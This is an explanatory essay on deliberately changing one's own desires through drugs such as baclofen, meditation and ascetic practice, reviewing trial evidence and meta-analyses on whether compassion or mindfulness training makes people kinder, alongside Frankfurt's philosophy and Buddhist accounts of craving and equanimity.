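# Changing One's Own Desires Through Meditation, Drugs and Ascetic Practice, and What It Does to Concern for Others

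## What does it mean to change one's own desires?

People's desires change with age, company and habit, mostly without anyone trying. But people have also long tried to change what they want on purpose. Buddhists and other contemplatives train attention and feeling to weaken craving or cultivate goodwill. Ascetics in many religions give up food, sex or property. Since the twentieth century, doctors and patients have also used drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain. Any of these methods might also alter a person's concern for others, meaning how much other people's welfare moves that person for its own sake, in feeling, in attitude and in action that requires sacrifice.

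Olivier Ameisen, a French physician dependent on alcohol, tried to change his desire to drink by experimenting on himself with baclofen, a muscle relaxant. He had already tried four other medicines for his dependence. He started at the conventional 30 mg a day and worked up to 270 mg. At that dose, according to the review *GABAB receptor ligands for the treatment of alcohol use disorder*, he stopped drinking and his craving disappeared "for the first time in my alcoholic life". The dose made him sleepy, so he reduced it to 120 mg, with an extra 40 mg in stressful situations, and the craving stayed under control.

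One man's report on himself is weak evidence about a drug, and later trials had conflicting results. In a trial of 320 patients, described in the review *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of alcohol use disorder*, baclofen at a target of 180 mg a day reduced craving but did not significantly increase abstinence compared with placebo. A Berlin trial of 56 patients, whose doctors adjusted each dose individually up to 270 mg, favoured the drug. De Beaurepaire and Rolland (2022), in *Baclofen in alcohol use disorder*, call its efficacy controversial and mention a possible excess of hospital admissions and deaths. De Beaurepaire and Jaury (2024), in *Baclofen in the treatment of alcohol use disorder*, report that France has nonetheless approved it for this use with no upper limit on the dose. The 320-patient result suggests that a drug can weaken a desire without much changing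 the behaviour that the desire seemed to drive.

Ameisen wanted to get rid of one desire, but a method that does this may also disturb other desires, including the desire for other people to do well. When people deliberately change what they want, does their concern for others survive, and if so, is it stronger, weaker or about the same?

Writers on AI also ask what it means to change one's own desires, because humans are the nearest precedent for an AI that could change its own motivations. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers a hypothetical human-like AI whose reward function (the rule that scores outcomes as good or bad) starts from humans' innate drives. Byrnes argues that if its designers lock in none of its values, they cannot predict what it will want later, but if they lock some in, they rule out moral growth and make the system brittle.

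### Wanting, wanting to want, and liking

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the usual vocabulary for Ameisen's situation in a 1971 paper on free will. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. In practice, the second-order desire is often a wish to be rid of a first-order one, as when Ameisen wanted a drink but wished he didn't.

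A second-order desire can be a wish to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but never wants it to lead him to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore uses a separate term, second-order volition, for wanting a particular desire to be the one that produces action. His unwilling addict has such a volition but takes the drug anyway, and can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. The essay *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, which compares Frankfurt with Buddhism, gives a milder example. Someone wants a chocolate chip cookie but wishes he didn't, and he has freedom of the will to the extent that he can do something about that desire.

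Whether a person ends up with the desires he wanted to have is an unreliable test of whether the change was good, because anything strong enough to change his first-order desires may also change his second-order ones, which are his desires about what to desire. Someone who has become indifferent to his family and is content to be so would pass the test afterwards, though his earlier self would have been appalled. A person's own satisfaction is therefore only part of the evidence, and the rest has to come from how he feels about and treats other people.

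Neuroscience also distinguishes wanting something from liking it, which everyday speech blurs. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how animal experiments changed their minds. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without words. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, yet they showed the normal signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution was put straight into their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats worked harder for food but liked it no better. Similarly,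 Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction distinguishes wanting a drug from liking it. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the brain's "wanting" system over-reactive to anything that signals the drug, and the change can last for years. Wanting grows while liking stays flat or falls. In extreme cases, people can want a drug without noticing that they do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported that both were worthless and delivered only salt water, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

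That experiment suggests that asking people what they want is an unreliable way to find out. Concern for others might also have separable parts, so that a person could still be glad when a friend recovers from an illness but have lost the motivation to visit. This is a guess by analogy, since the evidence concerns food and drugs.

### What the methods act on, and why people use them

Meditation works on attention and habit. Mindfulness meditation trains steady, accepting attention to present experience, so that a person notices an urge without having to act on it. Loving-kindness and compassion meditation rehearses a particular feeling by deliberately evoking goodwill towards oneself, friends, strangers and enemies. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, make the same distinction between observing whatever arises and eliciting something specific,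 and there is no reason to expect the two to affect concern for others in the same way.

Drugs and brain stimulation act directly on the brain's chemistry and circuits. They require no practice and little understanding, but they also affect whatever else depends on the same chemistry. Baclofen, for example, made Ameisen sleepy as well as reducing his desire for alcohol.

Asceticism is deliberate self-denial for a moral or religious end. Ascetics refuse to satisfy a desire but do not directly change it, and whether it then fades is an open question. Robinson and Berridge note that states such as appetite and stress can strengthen the pull of a reward cue, so hunger may make it harder to stop thinking about food. Craving also depends on whether the reward is available. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight, but it starts as landing approaches and they will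 soon be able to smoke. Hermits may likewise be calm because what they desire is unavailable, in which case their calm does not show that the desire has faded.

Real practices mix these. A silent retreat combines training with deprivation and a change of scene, and a person who takes a psychedelic drug usually does so in a carefully arranged setting. When such a combination changes someone, it is hard to tell which part caused the change.

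A person's reason for changing matters as much as the method. Some people take up a practice to become kinder or holier, while others want relief. Mindfulness programmes began with chronic pain patients, spread to people at risk of relapse into depression, and have since reached companies and armies. Other people never sought the change. For example, some Parkinson's patients develop an addiction-like syndrome from the medicine that treats their movement problems.

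Some of these cases are better evidence than others. A person who sets out to become more compassionate already cares about others, so finding him compassionate ten years later proves little. Side effects come closer to a natural experiment because nobody chose them and few people expected them. But they happen to people who are ill, and illness also changes motives.

### Deepens, erodes or amplifies

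On one view, changing one's desires, at least through contemplative training, deepens concern for others. The review *Spreading positive change* argues that people who practise nourishing positive feelings towards others will go on to treat them with more respect and seek out those in need. It cites work by Böckler and colleagues in which compassion-based practice, part of a training of up to nine months, increased altruistic behaviour. Many contemplatives would add that self-centred craving crowds out concern for others, so reducing it leaves more room for that concern.

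The opposite answer is that such changes erode concern for others. Concern is itself a desire, and an uncomfortable one, since it makes other people's suffering hurt. There is no obvious reason why a practice that weakens desire in general, or a drug that blunts distress in general, would leave it intact. On this view, practitioners as well as observers may find it hard to tell calm from indifference.

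On the amplifier view, a practice or drug strengthens the effect of whatever values and surroundings a person already has, and has no moral direction of its own. Kreplin and colleagues repeat the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard's example of a sniper who is fully mindful of his body, thoughts and intentions as he pulls the trigger. Steady attention makes him a better sniper, and traditional practitioners use such cases to argue that mindfulness without ethical teaching can go wrong.

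These answers predict different results. If a practice deepens concern for others, average concern should rise, even against a demanding comparison. If it erodes concern, the average should fall, perhaps more with heavier practice. If it amplifies whatever people start with, the average may hardly move, because kind people become kinder while callous people become more effective at being callous. A study that reports only averages cannot distinguish this from a practice that does nothing. Researchers also need to know where each person started and whether the spread between people widened. Different answers may well be right for different methods.

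### Measuring concern for others

*A systematic review of the effects of meditation on empathy, compassion, and pro-social behavior* (Luberto et al., 2017) defines empathy as understanding others' emotions, compassion as the desire to relieve their suffering, and prosocial behaviour as action intended to help. Someone can score high on any one of these and low on the others. A skilled torturer, for example, understands his victims' emotions but doesn't want to relieve their suffering.

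The easiest way to measure concern for others is to ask people about it. The Self-Report Altruism Scale has 20 statements, such as "I have given money to a charity", and people rate how often each applies to them, from never to very often. Their answers depend on memory, vanity and income. Meditation research has an additional problem because participants spend weeks learning to use the language of kindness before they are asked whether they are kind. The compassion measured may also be for oneself rather than others. Kreplin and colleagues point out that the compassion trials they reviewed used a scale of *self*-compassion as the main outcome. The trial *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* measured both kinds and found slightly larger gains in self-compassion.

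Laboratory tasks measure what people do with money instead of what they say. In the simplest, the dictator game, one player receives a sum, often about £10, and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. This controls the situation well, but it may not capture what people do outside the laboratory. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015), the same people filled in the altruism scale and played seven such games. On another day, as they left the laboratory, they walked into one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help. Behaviour in the games explained neither what people did in those situations nor what they said they had done in the past.

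The same two researchers pooled the earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between laboratory and field behaviour, according to Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*. Squaring that figure shows that one behaviour accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Wang and Navarro-Martinez then changed the dictator game step by step to resemble a real encounter with a charity collector. The recipient was in real need, players earned the money first, and giving happened face to face. The link between the game and donations to an actual collector on campus became much stronger, but the link with interest in volunteering, which they tested by email a few weeks later, did not. So a laboratory task can predict real giving if it resembles it closely enough, but a rise in one sort of generosity is poor evidence of a general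 increase in concern for others.

People ultimately care about how someone behaves over years, including the unglamorous sacrifices that questionnaires and games can't measure. But this long-term conduct is also the hardest to interpret. We can't observe how a monk would have behaved if he had never entered the monastery. Followers write the biographies of revered teachers, and they have reasons to leave things out. A person who lives where rules and companions make good behaviour easy may behave quite differently elsewhere.

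### Controls, expectations and effect sizes

The basic problem is that we can't compare a person who trained with a copy of the same person who didn't. The standard remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the training. This deals with self-selection, the tendency of people who choose a practice to differ beforehand from those who don't. But nobody can randomly assign people to twenty years in a monastery, so self-selection is hardest to rule out for the practices most likely to transform someone.

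Even in a randomised trial, the comparison group matters. If it sits on a waiting list (a passive control), any benefit of meditation may come from a friendly teacher, a weekly outing or the belief that meditation works. An active control group does something equally engaging. In the trials that Kreplin and colleagues reviewed, control activities ranged from watching a nature video to taking a time-management course. Matching people's expectations is harder. In one trial that measured them, the meditation group expected substantially more benefit than the group that did analytical training, although nobody had told the meditators that they were meditating. A researcher named Smith tried to match expectations by inventing a sham meditation technique, which was to sit in a dark room for 20 minutes twice a day and think about anything at all. He wrote a 71-page manual for it and gave it to an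 assistant, who did not know it was a sham and lectured the control group on its merits.

Researchers usually report the difference between groups as an effect size, most often Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average). Suppose 100 people take a compassion course and 100 take a time-management course, and each then plays the dictator game with £10. The compassion group gives £4.50 on average and the other group gives £4.00, with a standard deviation of £2 in both, so *d* = 0.50 / 2 = 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If giving follows a bell curve, about 60% of the compassion group gives more than the other group's average, compared with 50% if the course did nothing. If one person is picked at random from each group, the compassion trainee gives more about 57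 times in 100.

Even with 200 people, the 95% confidence interval in this example, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.03 to 0.53. It includes zero, so the trial does not rule out that the course had no effect. Researchers therefore pool many trials in a meta-analysis, usually giving more weight to the precise ones.

Kreplin and colleagues pooled trials and expressed effects as a correlation, *r*. With two groups of equal size, an *r* of 0.37 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8. For compassion they found an *r* of 0.36 in trials with passive controls and 0.37 in trials with active ones. They state in their abstract that compassion increased only in the trials with passive controls, because the interval for the active-control trials ran from −0.04 to 0.78 and so included zero. Since the two estimates were nearly the same and only the uncertainty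 differed, the active-control trials leave open whether the effect on compassion persists under a fair comparison. Pooling also cannot remove a bias that most of the trials share, such as a control group that expected less from its own course.

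## Does compassion or mindfulness training make people kinder?

In randomised trials, people who learn to meditate usually help others more than people who don't, at least when researchers test them soon after a session. The average difference is small to medium, and it is smaller in larger studies. Compassion training seems to make people more generous with money, but mindfulness training mostly does not. In some experiments, mindfulness has made people less helpful.

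### What the training involves

A mindfulness trainee sits still and attends to one thing, usually her breath. When she notices that her mind has wandered, she returns to the breath without scolding herself. Over the following days she extends the same attention to the rest of her body and then to her thoughts and emotions, which she watches come and go. Researchers call attention to a single object "focused attention" and attention to whatever arises "open monitoring". Most experiments on helping use focused attention, often through one short audio recording.

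In loving-kindness meditation, a trainee typically pictures someone she finds easy to love and silently wishes that person well, then extends the wish to herself, to strangers and eventually to people she dislikes. Compassion meditation is similar but concentrates on suffering. *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* describes a four-week programme of about 20 minutes a day. Trainees first steadied themselves by attending to their bodies. They then listened to the life story of someone who was suffering, imagined what that person might be experiencing, pictured the person as a small child, and repeated phrases such as "may you find peace". They also directed these wishes towards themselves and people they loved.

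Compassion training tells people what to feel, so trainees can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, hearing the language of loving-kindness was enough to make people more sensitive to the imagined pain of others, and the meditation itself had no additional effect. Secular mindfulness training has less of this problem because its instructions rarely mention other people. If mindfulness trainees become more helpful, following instructions is a less plausible explanation.

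### Giving money away

Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion training alters altruism and neural responses to suffering*, compared two weeks of compassion training in healthy adults with two weeks of training in reappraisal, which means reinterpreting an upsetting event so that it hurts less. Everyone then played an online game with strangers. *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* describes the rules. Player A has $10 and gives only $1 to Player B, who has nothing. The participant watches this and can then spend any part of her own $5 to move money from A to B, with every $1 she spends moving $2. If she spends $2, A and B end up with $5 each and she keeps $3. The compassion trainees moved more money to Player B than the reappraisal trainees did.

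The game leaves their motive unclear. Every dollar spent helps B and costs A, so someone angry with A would behave exactly like someone sorry for B. A later experiment, *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, used separate games for helping and punishing. Compassion trainees spent an average of $1.14 on helping and reappraisal trainees $0.61, but the groups did not differ in spending on punishment. This makes compassion a better explanation than anger. But only 30 people played the helping game, and part of the gap may come from reappraisal making people less generous, since it teaches them to be less upset by what they see.

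*Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011) compared compassion training with memory training, which has no obvious effect on sympathy. Participants steered a character through a maze against the clock to reach a treasure worth half a Swiss franc, and were told to earn as much as possible. Another player, looking for a different treasure, sometimes got stuck behind a gate that the participant could open at some cost to herself. People helped more after a short course of compassion training, while the memory group did not. Those who had practised compassion longer also helped more in rounds where the other player could not return the favour. However, participants chose how long to practise, and kinder people may have practised more.

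The ReSource project, a nine-month training programme in Germany, taught attention, feeling and perspective-taking in separate modules of about three months each, so that each module served as a demanding comparison for the others. The attention module resembled mindfulness training. The feeling module included loving-kindness meditation, and the perspective module had people practise observing their own thoughts and working out what others were thinking. In the 2018 analysis by Böckler and colleagues, it was the feeling module that increased altruistic behaviour. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* notes that this module did not increase behaviour that follows social norms, such as punishing someone for unfairness. Weng's group also found more helping but no increase in punishment after two weeks of training. The ReSource result is evidence that an absorbing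 course with a friendly teacher is not enough to make people generous.

All these games involve money, and a person might give more of it away because she cares less about it, without caring any more about the recipient. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* raises this possibility in its subtitle, with the question of whether mindfulness strengthens motivation towards others or makes monetary rewards less salient. Someone who has trained herself to want less in general may give away $5 easily but be no more willing to help in other situations.

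### Giving up a chair

In 2013, Condon and colleagues devised a test of kindness that involves no money and does not look like a test. A participant arrives at a waiting area with three chairs, two of them occupied by actors, and takes the third. A minute later, a woman on crutches and wearing a walking boot comes down the corridor, wincing. She sighs and leans against the wall, and the actors ignore her. The participant then has two minutes to offer the woman the seat. The actors make this harder, because people are less likely to help when others who could help do nothing.

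In the 2013 experiment, some participants had just finished eight weeks of mindfulness or compassion meditation taught by a Buddhist lama, and the others were on a waiting list. Only 16% of the waiting-list group gave up their chair, and both meditation groups were more likely to do so. Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015), in *Mindfulness and Compassion*, repeated the test with a stronger comparison. They randomly assigned students to use either the mindfulness app Headspace or the brain-training app Lumosity for about ten minutes a day over three weeks. The Headspace sessions did not mention compassion or loving-kindness. Of the 27 Headspace users, 10 (37%) gave up their chair, compared with 4 of the 29 Lumosity users (14%).

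If one fewer meditator had stood up, this difference would not have been statistically significant. Berry, Hoerr and colleagues (2020), in *Does Mindfulness Training without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?*, list four experiments that used this test or a close variant. Mindfulness increased helping in all four, with effect sizes from 0.27 to 1.16, but the experiments compared only 190 people in total and came from a small circle of researchers. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

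It is also unclear what changed in the people who stood up. Lim and colleagues tested how well participants identified emotions from faces and voices, and both groups averaged 0.68 out of 1, so a better ability to read pain does not explain why the meditators helped. The researchers suggest that mindfulness may instead increase attention to everything, or reduce bias towards oneself. If attention is the explanation, the meditators may have noticed the crutches sooner and so acted within the two minutes. That would still be good for the woman on crutches, but it would not show that the meditators had come to care more about other people.

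### Feeling another's pain and wanting to relieve it

Psychologists distinguish empathic concern, or compassion, from empathic distress. Empathic concern is feeling for someone who suffers, and it reliably leads people to help. Empathic distress is sharing the person's pain until it becomes one's own, which tends to make people withdraw or help only to make themselves feel better. In an experiment by Batson and colleagues, which Berry and colleagues describe, people who imagined how a sufferer felt experienced mostly concern, while people who imagined how they themselves would feel in the sufferer's place experienced both concern and distress.

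Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer, two of the researchers on the Zurich maze game, have argued that repeatedly sharing other people's pain can lead to burnout. They and their colleagues later tested this by training the same people first in empathy and then in compassion. After the empathy training, participants felt worse than before when they watched films of people in distress. The compassion training reversed this and added positive feelings such as warmth, although the films were just as grim. The two trainings also changed activity in different brain networks. The experiment shows that compassion training can make it easier to face suffering, but it didn't measure whether people then do more to help.

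Designers of compassion courses now try to use this distinction. The four-week programme described above aimed to teach equanimity as well as compassion, so that other people's suffering would not overwhelm the trainees, and its recordings used the motto "soft front, strong back". Mindfulness may have a similar effect without any instruction in kindness. In three experiments by Berry and colleagues, mindfulness trainees wrote more comforting emails to a stranger whom other players had left out of an online game, and then included that stranger more when they played themselves. The trainees' empathic concern, but not their empathic distress, statistically explained the extra helping.

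These findings weaken the argument that a practice which blunts distress must also erode concern for others. Training can apparently lower distress while preserving or even strengthening the wish to help, so the two seem at least partly separate.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Four reviews have pooled these trials and reached different conclusions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation* (Luberto et al., 2018) concludes that meditation can improve prosocial emotions and behaviour, while Kreplin and colleagues (2018) conclude that its effects are limited. The most recent review, *Others in Mind* (2023), finds a small benefit that may be short-lived.

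| Review | What it covers | Average effect size | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreplin and colleagues | 22 trials of any meditation in healthy adults, 16 of them pooled | about 0.54 (reported as *r* = 0.26) | 61% of trials weak in quality, none strong |
| Luberto and colleagues | 26 trials, 18 of them of compassion or loving-kindness meditation | 0.40 for self-reports, 0.45 for observed outcomes | 15 trials compared meditation with a waiting list or no treatment |
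| Berry and colleagues | 29 samples, mindfulness without ethical teaching, observed behaviour only | 0.43 | small studies with large effects |
| *Others in Mind* | 24 mindfulness interventions, observed behaviour only | 0.27 | publication bias |

The two 2018 reviews differ less in their results than in their conclusions. If anything, the sceptical review found the larger average effect. It is pessimistic because the trials were of poor quality and because of how the results differed between groups of trials. As the previous section explained, compassion rose by almost the same amount whether the comparison group was active or passive, and only the uncertainty differed. The same caution applies to the reviewers' finding that compassion increased only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study. The average effect was *r* = 0.42 in those trials and 0.26 in the others, but the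 estimate for the others was too imprecise to rule out zero, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Even so, the teacher effect is plausible, because a teacher who hopes that meditation works may pass that hope on to students. A co-author taught the meditation in about half the trials that Kreplin and colleagues reviewed. Berry and colleagues saw the same tendency in a separate set of mindfulness trials, with an effect of 0.61 when a co-author taught and 0.41 otherwise, though again the difference could be due to chance.

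Researchers' hopes also seem to have affected how they reported their results. In nearly half the studies in Kreplin's review, they treated results that narrowly missed statistical significance as worth reporting. In one paper, they described a *p*-value of 0.069 as marginally significant when the result favoured meditation, and on the next page described the same value as non-significant when the result did not.

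The reviews also define kindness differently. Kreplin's includes compassion for oneself. Berry and colleagues excluded questionnaires and counted only behavior, including refraining from harm, such as choosing not to blast an opponent with noise. Their average effect was 0.43, but it differed by outcome. Mindfulness had an effect of 0.55 on comforting or assisting someone in distress, 0.54 on holding back from retaliation, and 0.03 on generosity with money (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.23). So a review that includes many dictator games will find a smaller average effect than one that includes many comforting emails.

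The generosity trials were also the largest. The three biggest in Berry's table, with 414, 331 and 251 people, all used games with money to measure giving or cooperation, and their effects were −0.14, 0.16 and −0.03. Because the large trials are mostly the ones about money, it is hard to tell whether mindfulness fails to make people generous or small studies exaggerate its effects on everything. There is some evidence that small studies exaggerate. Across all 29 samples, effects were 0.002 lower for each additional participant, so a trial with 250 people would typically show an effect 0.4 lower than one with 50.

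The result for comforting people in distress is less secure because seven of the 13 samples behind it came from Berry's own research group. A different group, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, used the same two measures, the comforting emails and the online game, and found an effect of only 0.10 when they compared mindfulness with relaxation. This one failure doesn't cancel several successes, but the field needs independent checks of this kind.

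Publication bias affects all these averages, because journals tend to publish positive results and researchers tend to leave negative ones unpublished. When Berry and colleagues adjusted for the estimated results of the missing studies, their average fell from 0.43 to 0.32. They also used the pattern of *p*-values in the significant results to estimate that 31% of them would be significant again if the studies were repeated, with a plausible range from 8% to 62%. None of the studies in their review had published its hypotheses and methods in advance, which would have made selective reporting harder.

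*Others in Mind* probably gives the most accurate estimate for mindfulness, an average effect of 0.27, though the real figure may be lower because the review also found publication bias. That is about the size of the effect in the previous section's invented example, in which one group gave £4.50 and the other £4.00. The review also found a somewhat stronger link (0.38) between helpfulness and how mindful people naturally are, but that comes from correlational studies, in which kindness might lead to mindfulness or a third trait might lead to both.

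### When mindfulness makes people less helpful

In 2021, Michael Poulin and colleagues divided people by whether they saw themselves mainly as separate individuals or mainly in terms of their relationships. After a brief mindfulness exercise, people who saw themselves in terms of their relationships helped more than a control group, while those who saw themselves as separate individuals helped less.

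That experiment alone could not show that people's view of themselves was responsible, since that view may go along with many other traits. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned participants to think of themselves in one way or the other before meditating, and the same pattern appeared. As the amplifier view predicts, mindfulness seems to have strengthened whatever orientation people brought to it, even when the researchers had prompted that orientation a few minutes earlier.

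Andrew Hafenbrack and colleagues found a different kind of harm. In experiments with more than 1,400 people, participants recalled or imagined having wronged someone, and some then did a breathing meditation. The meditators felt less guilty and were less inclined to make amends. Loving-kindness meditation led to more willingness to make amends than the breathing exercise. In earlier experiments, which Berry's review includes, Hafenbrack and other colleagues found that mindfulness increased helping among people at work.

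The finding about guilt complicates the hopeful conclusion about distress, because guilt is one of the main reasons people apologise, repay what they owe and change their behaviour. When meditation takes away the distress of sharing someone's pain, it may leave people more able to help, but when it takes away the guilt of having caused the pain, it also removes a reason to put things right. The evidence on retaliation fits this account, since anger is also an unpleasant feeling that leads people to act. Mindfulness seems to weaken the influence of strong feelings in general, so whether it improves someone's behaviour depends on what those feelings would have led her to do. It would benefit a person prone to revenge and the people around her, but someone who has just let down a friend might do better to feel guilty for a while.

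The size of the guilt effect in ordinary life is unknown. Minutes after meditating, most participants described what they would do or how they would divide a small sum. People who feel less guilty for an hour may still apologise the next day. But habitual meditators often practise when something is troubling them, so a short-lived effect could matter if it recurs when guilt is useful.

### Does it help to teach ethics as well?

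These results would not surprise the Buddhist critics who use the example of the mindful sniper. In their tradition, training in attention belongs with ethical teaching about how to use the clarity it brings.

Chen and Jordan tested the effect of such teaching on Canadian students. Participants listened to a ten-minute recording each day for six days. One group practised ordinary mindfulness, a second did the same exercises with added reflections on doing no harm and on how all living beings depend on one another, and a control group analysed poems. The researchers described all three as mindfulness exercises so that participants' expectations would be similar. Afterwards everyone received $15 for taking part, read about a homeless widow with a three-year-old son, and could donate some of the $15 to a charity that wanted to build her a house.

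The students who had received the ethical teaching gave more than the control group, who had read poems. Those who had practised mindfulness alone gave slightly less than the control group on average. But students who were already high in empathy gave more after either kind of mindfulness, so the less empathic students in the mindfulness-only group must have given less than similar students in the control group. This resembles Poulin's result, with a different trait and a real cost to giving.

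The ethical teaching may have worked without the meditation. Chen and Jordan had no group that heard about harm and interdependence but did not meditate, and a week of such reminders might lead anyone to give more money. The final sample also included only 621 of the 926 students who started. Still, this is one of the largest experiments in the field, and one of the few with a control condition that resembled the treatment.

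Pooled trials do not confirm that ethical teaching makes a difference. *Others in Mind* found no significant difference between interventions that included it and those that did not, and an earlier meta-analysis by Donald and colleagues reached the same conclusion. However, Berry and colleagues object that Donald's analysis mixed randomised trials with comparisons between existing meditators and non-meditators. Comparisons across trials are also hard to interpret because trials that teach ethics differ from the rest in length, teachers, participants and measures. Chen and Jordan changed only the ethical content, so their result deserves more weight on this question than its size alone would suggest. A pooled average cannot show whether ethical teaching mainly protects less empathic people, which we would expect if the critics are right.

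### How long the effects last

In Berry's review, 72% of the samples had just one session of training, and nearly all of those were tested immediately afterwards. The eight samples with longer training had a similar average effect (0.41), but without one strong study the confidence interval included zero.

The pooled trials do not show the greater benefit from longer training that we would expect if meditation worked like physical exercise. *Others in Mind* found no difference between short and long interventions, and a broader review by Sedlmeier and colleagues found that short training had larger effects than long training on positive psychological outcomes. Sedlmeier and colleagues tentatively attributed this to expectations. People who have just done something they believe is good for them may briefly behave accordingly. Alternatively, a session may make people helpful by putting them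 in a temporary state of calm attention, rather than by changing them lastingly.

Few researchers have checked whether people are still kinder months after the training. Of the 26 trials in Luberto's review, only four followed participants up, for between eight weeks and a year. Two of these relied on self-reports, and participants in both still rated themselves as more empathic or compassionate. The other two used observable measures. One found that the improvement had lasted five months, and the other, with young children, had found no improvement in the first place.

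A year is also short compared with the lifetimes that monks and other committed practitioners spend meditating. The trials recruited mostly healthy volunteers, many of them students, who practised for minutes a day and whose desires stayed much the same. Buddhist teachers aim to end craving altogether, and no randomised trial has tested how that affects concern for others.

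## If craving ends, does compassion end with it?

The trials stop well short of the end of craving, so the best accounts of what a person would be like without it come from traditions that aimed at it. Buddhists, Stoics and Christian monks all faced much the same objection:

1. To help someone for her own sake, a person must want her to fare well.
2. Buddhist training aims to end desire, and Stoic and monastic training aim to end passion.
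3. So anyone who completes the training has no motive left to help.

If the argument is sound, we can infer little from the extra kindness that researchers measure in beginners about adepts, who may be calm because they no longer want anything for anyone. The usual reply is that "desire" changes meaning between the argument's first and second steps. Helping requires some motive, but the training ends only a grasping or panicky kind. This reply is coherent, but it holds for people only if they can lose one kind of motive and keep the other. Robinson and Berridge's rats still enjoyed sugar after losing all drive to get it, which shows that an animal can lose a great deal of motivation at once.

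### Craving and the wish to act

In the early discourse *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, the brahmin Uṇṇābha raises a related puzzle with Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant. Ānanda tells him that monks live the holy life to abandon desire, and that they do so through a concentration founded on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that nobody can abandon desire by means of desire, so the path must be endless. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the monastery and whether that desire subsided once he got there, and Uṇṇābha agrees that it did. In the same way, an arahant, a person who has completed the path, once wanted to complete it and no longer does.

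Ānanda's answer bears on compassion, though he was not talking about it. Uṇṇābha's desire subsided because he got what he wanted. A wish for other people to be free of suffering is not fulfilled when the arahant's own suffering stops, so this model gives no reason for that wish to subside. But Ānanda also describes the arahant as someone who has done the task and laid down the burden, which sounds like a person with nothing left to do.

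Buddhist teachers usually answer this objection by distinguishing two words. In *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of his *Buddhadhamma*, the Thai monk Payutto explains craving (*taṇhā*) as desire that stems from likes and dislikes, such as wanting to obtain whatever is agreeable to the senses and get rid of whatever is disagreeable. *Chanda* is a broader word for the wish to do something, and it can be wholesome. Wanting a beggar moved along because he is unpleasant to look at is *taṇhā*, while wanting him to have a meal is *chanda*.

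The Pali vocabulary does not match the doctrine neatly. The word for the desire that Ānanda's monks abandon is *chanda*, which has the sense of *taṇhā* there, according to a translator's note in BuddhaDust's *Samyutta Nikaya*. So the distinction has to rest on what a desire is like rather than on the word used for it, and many ordinary desires are mixed. A mother wants her son to recover both because she loves him and because she could not bear to lose him.

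### Equanimity and its near enemy

Buddhaghosa, who compiled the meditation manual *Visuddhimagga* in about the fifth century, gives the fullest account of the motives that are supposed to survive the end of craving. He describes four attitudes to cultivate towards all beings, often called the four immeasurables: loving-kindness, compassion, gladness at others' success, and equanimity. All four begin with "zeal consisting in desire to act" (trans. Ñāṇamoli, 1956), so on his account goodwill requires some form of desire.

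Each attitude has a "far enemy", which is its opposite, and a "near enemy", which is similar enough to be mistaken for it. The far enemy of compassion is cruelty and its near enemy is grief. Buddhaghosa says that a compassionate person cannot bear others' suffering, but that compassion has failed when it produces sorrow. Psychologists draw a similar line between empathic concern and empathic distress, and the experiments in the last section suggest that training can raise one without the other.

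Buddhaghosa calls the near enemy of equanimity the equanimity of unknowing. A foolish person who stays unmoved because he doesn't see the danger in something looks, from outside, just like someone who sees the danger and stays steady. As a safeguard, Buddhaghosa lets a meditator cultivate equanimity only after reaching deep absorption through the other attitudes, just as a builder cannot put up rafters before the scaffolding and the frame. He compares the finished practitioner to a mother of four sons. She wants the small child to grow up, the sick one to get well and the young man to enjoy his youth for long, and she doesn't worry about the one who is busy with his own affairs.

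Other passages give the objection more support. Equanimity arises from the thought that beings own their deeds, so their happiness depends on their own choices. A person could easily use that thought to excuse doing nothing. Buddhaghosa also says that a meditator who abides in equanimity has no further concern such as "May beings be happy", and he calls this the state of an onlooker. He says the general purpose of all four attitudes is the bliss of insight and a good rebirth, which benefit the meditator.

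The most charitable reading is that these are states to enter in turn, so the mother can be unconcerned about her busy son and nurse the sick one on the same afternoon. But she must then judge correctly which son needs her, and being calm does not enable her to do that.

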